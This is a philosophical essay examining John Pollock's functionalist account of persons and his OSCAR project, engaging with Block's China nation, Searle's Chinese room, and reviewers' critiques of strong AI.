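Even if people are physical objects, Pollock still has to say what kind of organisation makes something a person, and why that organisation would be enough regardless of what the thing is made of.

### Broken carburettors

For Pollock, a functional description of a kind of thing is correct when the laws of nature guarantee that a thing of that kind, with its usual structure and in its usual circumstances, will fit the description. For example, a carburettor in good order, on a working engine with petrol in the tank, fits the description "feeds fuel to the engine", and will continue to fit it as long as nothing changes. In a vacuum it would feed the engine no fuel, but it would still be a carburettor, because its structure would be the same and carburettors are not normally in a vacuum.

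A carburettor with a missing part is a harder case because its structure has changed. In a note, Pollock suggests looking at the structure that remains. Things with that structure normally have the missing part too, so we can count the part's presence among the normal circumstances. The description then applies to things with the remaining structure, even though this carburettor feeds no fuel.

As it stands, this account is too broad. Things built like a carburettor's float normally have the rest of a carburettor around them, and in those circumstances fuel reaches the engine, so the account wrongly counts a float as a carburettor. Pollock needs to limit how much of a thing's structure we can treat as part of its circumstances, and he doesn't. This matters more for persons than for carburettors, since a brain stem normally has the rest of a person around it and so would count as a person.

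Pollock treats mental states in the same way. In his view, a man wishes it were time for lunch if he is in a physical state that, given how he is built, normally plays the role of such a wish. He may still have the wish when a cosmic ray makes one of his neurons fire or a strong magnet near his skull makes him smell vinegar. David Lewis, whose 1972 version of functionalism Pollock was trying to improve, had assumed that descriptions of these roles hold without exception, but every useful description of a human being has exceptions.

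### The test for a person

In the passage Banaji quotes, Pollock's test for a person is whether we can map a thing's states onto ours so that it counts as "for the most part rational".

A garden robot illustrates the mapping. Rain on its sensor normally puts it into state 12. It is always in state 30, and the two states together produce state 45, which sends it to the shed. The robot does what a rational person would do if we pair 12 with the belief that it is raining, 30 with the desire to stay dry and 45 with the intention to take shelter, but not if we pair 12 with the belief that the shed is on fire. To be a person, the robot would have to remain rational under one pairing across something like a whole mental life. For example, it would have to give up the belief about rain on discovering that the sprinkler was on.

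The book's fourth chapter, *The Physical Basis for Mentality*, has a section called "Attenuated Rational Functionalism". The word "rational" is important because much of human psychology has little to do with reasoning well, such as getting tired or having a tune stuck in one's head. A machine with no counterpart to these could still pass Pollock's test.

It is less clear how many kinds of human state the machine can lack. A thermostat counts as perfectly rational if we pair its two states with the beliefs that the room is cold and that it is warm. If the test requires a counterpart for every kind of human state, the thermostat fails, but so does a person who was born blind. Pollock presumably wanted a requirement between these two extremes, since he expected his machine to have desires, fears and intentions as well as beliefs.

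### Do the mappings come too cheaply?

A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. Someone could pair ten successive states of the rock with the ten steps by which Oscar works out that a tiger is only a reflection. Under that mapping, the rock would count as having done the same reasoning as Oscar.

The law-of-nature clause rules out the rock. Oscar's machine table also covers what he would do with other inputs, such as a growl from behind him, and a correct description has to hold for these too. Nothing about the rock guarantees that a growl would have put it into the state we paired with "there is a tiger after all". *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), by the philosopher Ned Block, also makes the point that a system's organisation at a given time includes what it would have done with a different input or in a different state.

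However, the clause doesn't exclude every trivial mapping. For example, a recorder could have a clock and do nothing but store every input it receives, in order. Oscar's table determines which state he would be in after any history of inputs, so we can pair the recorder's contents with that state. When a new input arrives, the recorder stores it, and its new contents are paired with the state Oscar would have gone into next. The laws of nature guarantee this for every possible input. So the recorder satisfies the clause, and under this mapping it reasons as well as Oscar does, even though whoever worked out the mapping did all the reasoning.

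The formal definition in Pollock's 2005 appendix allows this because it lets any set of physical states realise a state of the machine, as long as the transitions are correct. The definition covers inputs but not actions. Requiring the right actions would exclude the bare recorder, but not a recorder attached to an enormous list of what to do after each possible history.

Another requirement in the same paper would help, although Pollock introduced it to settle where in a computer a window is. A machine's states have to be built up from objects, such as individual thoughts, and each object has to be realised by a part of the machine whose physical properties play the role of the object's own properties. The recorder has no obvious part that is its belief about the tiger. But an opponent could say that its whole memory realises every belief. Pollock has no rule against this, and he allows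 that a neural network might store each piece of information across the whole network. To rule this out, he needs to say which physical properties are too contrived to count.

### How rational do people have to be?

Pollock's test compares machines with people, so it would be a problem for the test if people failed it. The book assumes that people are "overwhelmingly rational". In *Pollock on How to Build a Person*, Marras calls this assumption panglossian and says that the theory doesn't need it, because it is a theory of competence, not performance. Someone who knows how to add still has that competence when he is tired and gets sums wrong. Similarly, a theory of how the mind is built can include the ability to reason well without predicting that people usually will.

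Marras is right that Pollock doesn't need a claim as strong as "overwhelmingly". But Pollock does need more than competence, because a functional description is correct only if things of that kind tend to be in circumstances in which they conform to it. If people spent most of their lives too tired or frightened to think clearly, "reasons rationally" would not correctly describe them, even if they could reason well when rested and calm.

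By 2005 Pollock claimed only that people "generally behave pretty rationally". He pointed out that we assume this when we try to work out what other people are doing, and that people who decide they are being irrational often try to change. He also accepted that rules for forming and revising beliefs would never describe all of thinking. They probably leave out much of vision, pattern matching and retrieving memories. He did not think this was a problem, since a description of a computer's operating system is useful even though it leaves out how pressing a key produces a signal.

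### Reasoning without meanings

Pollock left meanings out of his account of reasoning because he thought the steps of reasoning depend only on the form of thoughts. Someone who believes "if the lamp is red, the wall may be white" and "the lamp is red" can conclude that the wall may be white, and the same inference works with sentences about any other subject. Marras reports that Pollock thought the only states that matter to reasoning are those we can tell apart by their form, which introspection can detect.

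Philosophers often illustrate the difference between form and content with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth would have thoughts about different liquids. But when thirsty, both would reason in the same steps and go to the tap, so a theory of those steps can ignore which liquid they are thinking about.

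This means that correct reasoning is not enough to give Oscar's thoughts their content, and Pollock needs both the reasoning and the content if his machine is literally to think about tigers. Oscar's thoughts could still have content, because a machine with cameras and a body can interact with tigers in ways that a bare list of symbols cannot.

### Ned Block's nation

Block thought that functionalists must be either chauvinists, who deny minds to things that have them, or liberals, who ascribe minds to things that don't. Pollock's test ignores what a thing is made of, so he is more at risk of liberalism. *Troubles with Functionalism* contains the best-known example of where that might lead.

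Block imagines a body that looks human. Inside its head, signals from the sense organs switch on lights, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the current state. A crowd of little men watches the lights and the card and presses the buttons. One man's only job is to wait until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. Each of the others handles a different combination. Together they carry out a machine table that describes you, so the body responds as you would.

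In the larger version, the government of China persuades a billion citizens to do this work for an hour. They communicate with one another and with the body by two-way radio, and satellites display the current state overhead. According to functionalism, the whole system now has a mind like yours. Block thinks this is very doubtful, especially for feelings such as pain. He admits that a lump of grey brain tissue seems no more likely to feel anything than a crowd of little men. But we know that we have both brains and feelings, and we know nothing comparable about the crowd.

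Pollock agreed with Block that the nation would have no mental states, and said that his theory does not imply otherwise. A functional description of a system is correct only if the system's physical structure guarantees, by the laws of nature, that the system will behave as described. The citizens of China are presumably free agents, so there is no such guarantee, and the nation is not running a cognitive machine.

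Pollock probably means that nothing stable in a citizen's make-up ensures that she will keep following her instructions. She might get bored and go home. He can hardly mean that the citizens are exempt from the laws of physics, since he thinks people are physical objects. Block had discussed breakdowns, such as a flood of the Yangtze, and compared them to a bomb in a computer. But nothing from outside interferes with a citizen who gets bored and goes home, so Block had not already answered Pollock's reply.

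Pollock's reply does badly, however, with another of Block's examples. Block imagines people much smaller than electrons who decide to fly tiny spaceships exactly as our elementary particles move, so that the ships form what seem to be oxygen and carbon. If you lived nearby, breathing the air and eating the vegetables, after a few years your body would consist mainly of spaceships. Block thinks you could still think and feel pain, and it is hard to disagree, since your nerves would work just as they did before. But the pilots are as free as the citizens of China. If their freedom means that your body no longer has a correct functional description, Pollock has to say that you gradually stopped being a person as the spaceships replaced your original matter. If the pilots are reliable enough for the description to be correct, then a nation of sufficiently reliable citizens could have a correct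 functional description too.

The reply depends on the citizens having a choice about what they do, and Block could replace each of them with a simple relay that has none. Pollock conceded that someone could in principle build a structure out of human beings that was bound by physical law to conform. He thought it would then no longer be obvious that the structure did not support a person with mental states, though "not a human person of course".

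Pollock's real answer to Block is to concede that an enormous and very odd object might be a person if it had the right organisation. The main evidence against him is Block's intuition that this is absurd. That intuition carries some weight, but Block himself calls such intuitions "notoriously fallible", and few people have firm views about what a billion relays could feel.

Much the same applies to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese questions. Pollock could say that the room has no functional description because the man is free to stop, but that reply would not work if a mechanism followed the rules instead. He would then have to say that, if anyone understands Chinese, it is a person who supervenes on the whole running system, not the man or the mechanism.

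### From the meaning of "pain" to a law of nature

The book's functionalism is analytic, meaning that it treats a mental state's role as part of what the word for the state means. Pollock's 2005 version is contingent, because it treats the link between state and role as a law of nature. This version is still partly a matter of definition, because the law ties each mental state to a state of the cognitive machine, and the machine is by definition in that state when the body is in one of the physical states that realise it.

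Pollock's theory became harder to refute with imaginary cases when he restated it as a law of nature. Block says his argument needs only the metaphysical possibility of a body run by little men, even if the laws of nature rule it out. That may be enough against someone who says that pain is identical to a functional state. But in 2005 Pollock claimed only that the two go together by law, so a world with different laws is not a counterexample.

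But the change also weakens the case for strong AI. If the book's analysis is correct, a machine that passes the test is a person, just as an unmarried man is a bachelor. If the connection is a law of nature, we need evidence for it, and the evidence so far comes from human beings and perhaps other animals. In all of them, the states that play the role of pain are states of living nerve cells, so we can't determine by observing people whether the law is that anything in such a state is in pain, or only that any living nervous system in such a state is.

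Pollock's best reply would be that mentioning nerve cells adds nothing to the explanation. We explain why a man in pain pulls his hand away, and why he avoids the stove the next day, by how his states affect one another, and the explanation would be the same if those states were made of something else. This is a reasonable argument for the broader law, but it is weaker for the feeling of pain than for the behaviour, because pain's role explains the behaviour much better than it explains why pain hurts.

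At the end of the 2005 paper, Pollock says that a person exists only if his body implements a cognitive machine, and adds in brackets that he thinks this is also sufficient. He is right to be cautious about sufficiency, partly because it is unclear what counts as a cognitive machine. Pollock says that the visual system is one virtual machine running on the body and that reasoning about what to believe is another, but neither is a person by itself. The machine has to do everything that the person does. He doesn't say how much that is for a kitten or a newborn baby, both of which think to some extent.

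### OSCAR in 1990, and what reviewers made of it

The book's last chapter turns from what a person is to how to build one. According to Osman, the machine must, among other things, form hypotheses that it can withdraw when the evidence goes against them, and monitor its own sensors. It also needs shortcuts, because nobody has time to reason out where a tennis ball will land. Pollock called these shortcuts "quick and inflexible" because, if the ball is heading for a wall, they can't predict its path until after it has bounced. In 1990 OSCAR was a program that reasoned and not yet a robot. Osman reports that it could work through a sequence of reasoning in about the time a human would need, while rival systems could take hours over a simple one. Given the liar paradox (a man says that he always lies), it detected that further reasoning was making no progress and went on to something else. It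 could not yet find a relevant fact in a large memory as fast as people do, or judge whether its conclusions were true as well as logical. By December 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but Pollock's test is about a system's inner organisation, not its performance.

Osman found it "simply amazing" that researchers felt they understood minds well enough to mimic them in silicon, though he did not expect a complete Oscar soon. Pollock's claim that a machine could be a person is stronger than the claim that it could mimic a mind, since Block's nation mimics one too.

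Banaji was the most favourable of the reviewers. She thought it unfair to complain that a discipline only 41 years old had not yet built an intelligence, and recalled that Lord Kelvin had once successfully opposed a correct view of the age of the earth. She suspected that some resistance to strong AI was a bias in favour of our own species. She left the last chapter's proposals for others to evaluate, but expected the attempt to build a person to provide evidence for or against critics such as Searle. The attempt could show whether a machine built to Pollock's design reasons well, but Searle could accept that it does and still deny that it understands anything, so the result would not be evidence for or against his objection.

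A 1993 critique concluded that Pollock's project could at best produce impressive weak AI, meaning programs that are useful or imitate thought without having minds, and could not realistically aim at strong AI. Its main reason was that Pollock had not shown that mental events and persons are physical. If that is right, he was not justified in being confident that his machine would be a person. But a gap in his argument is not evidence that the machine would not be a person, and the conclusion that strong AI was out of reach requires such evidence.
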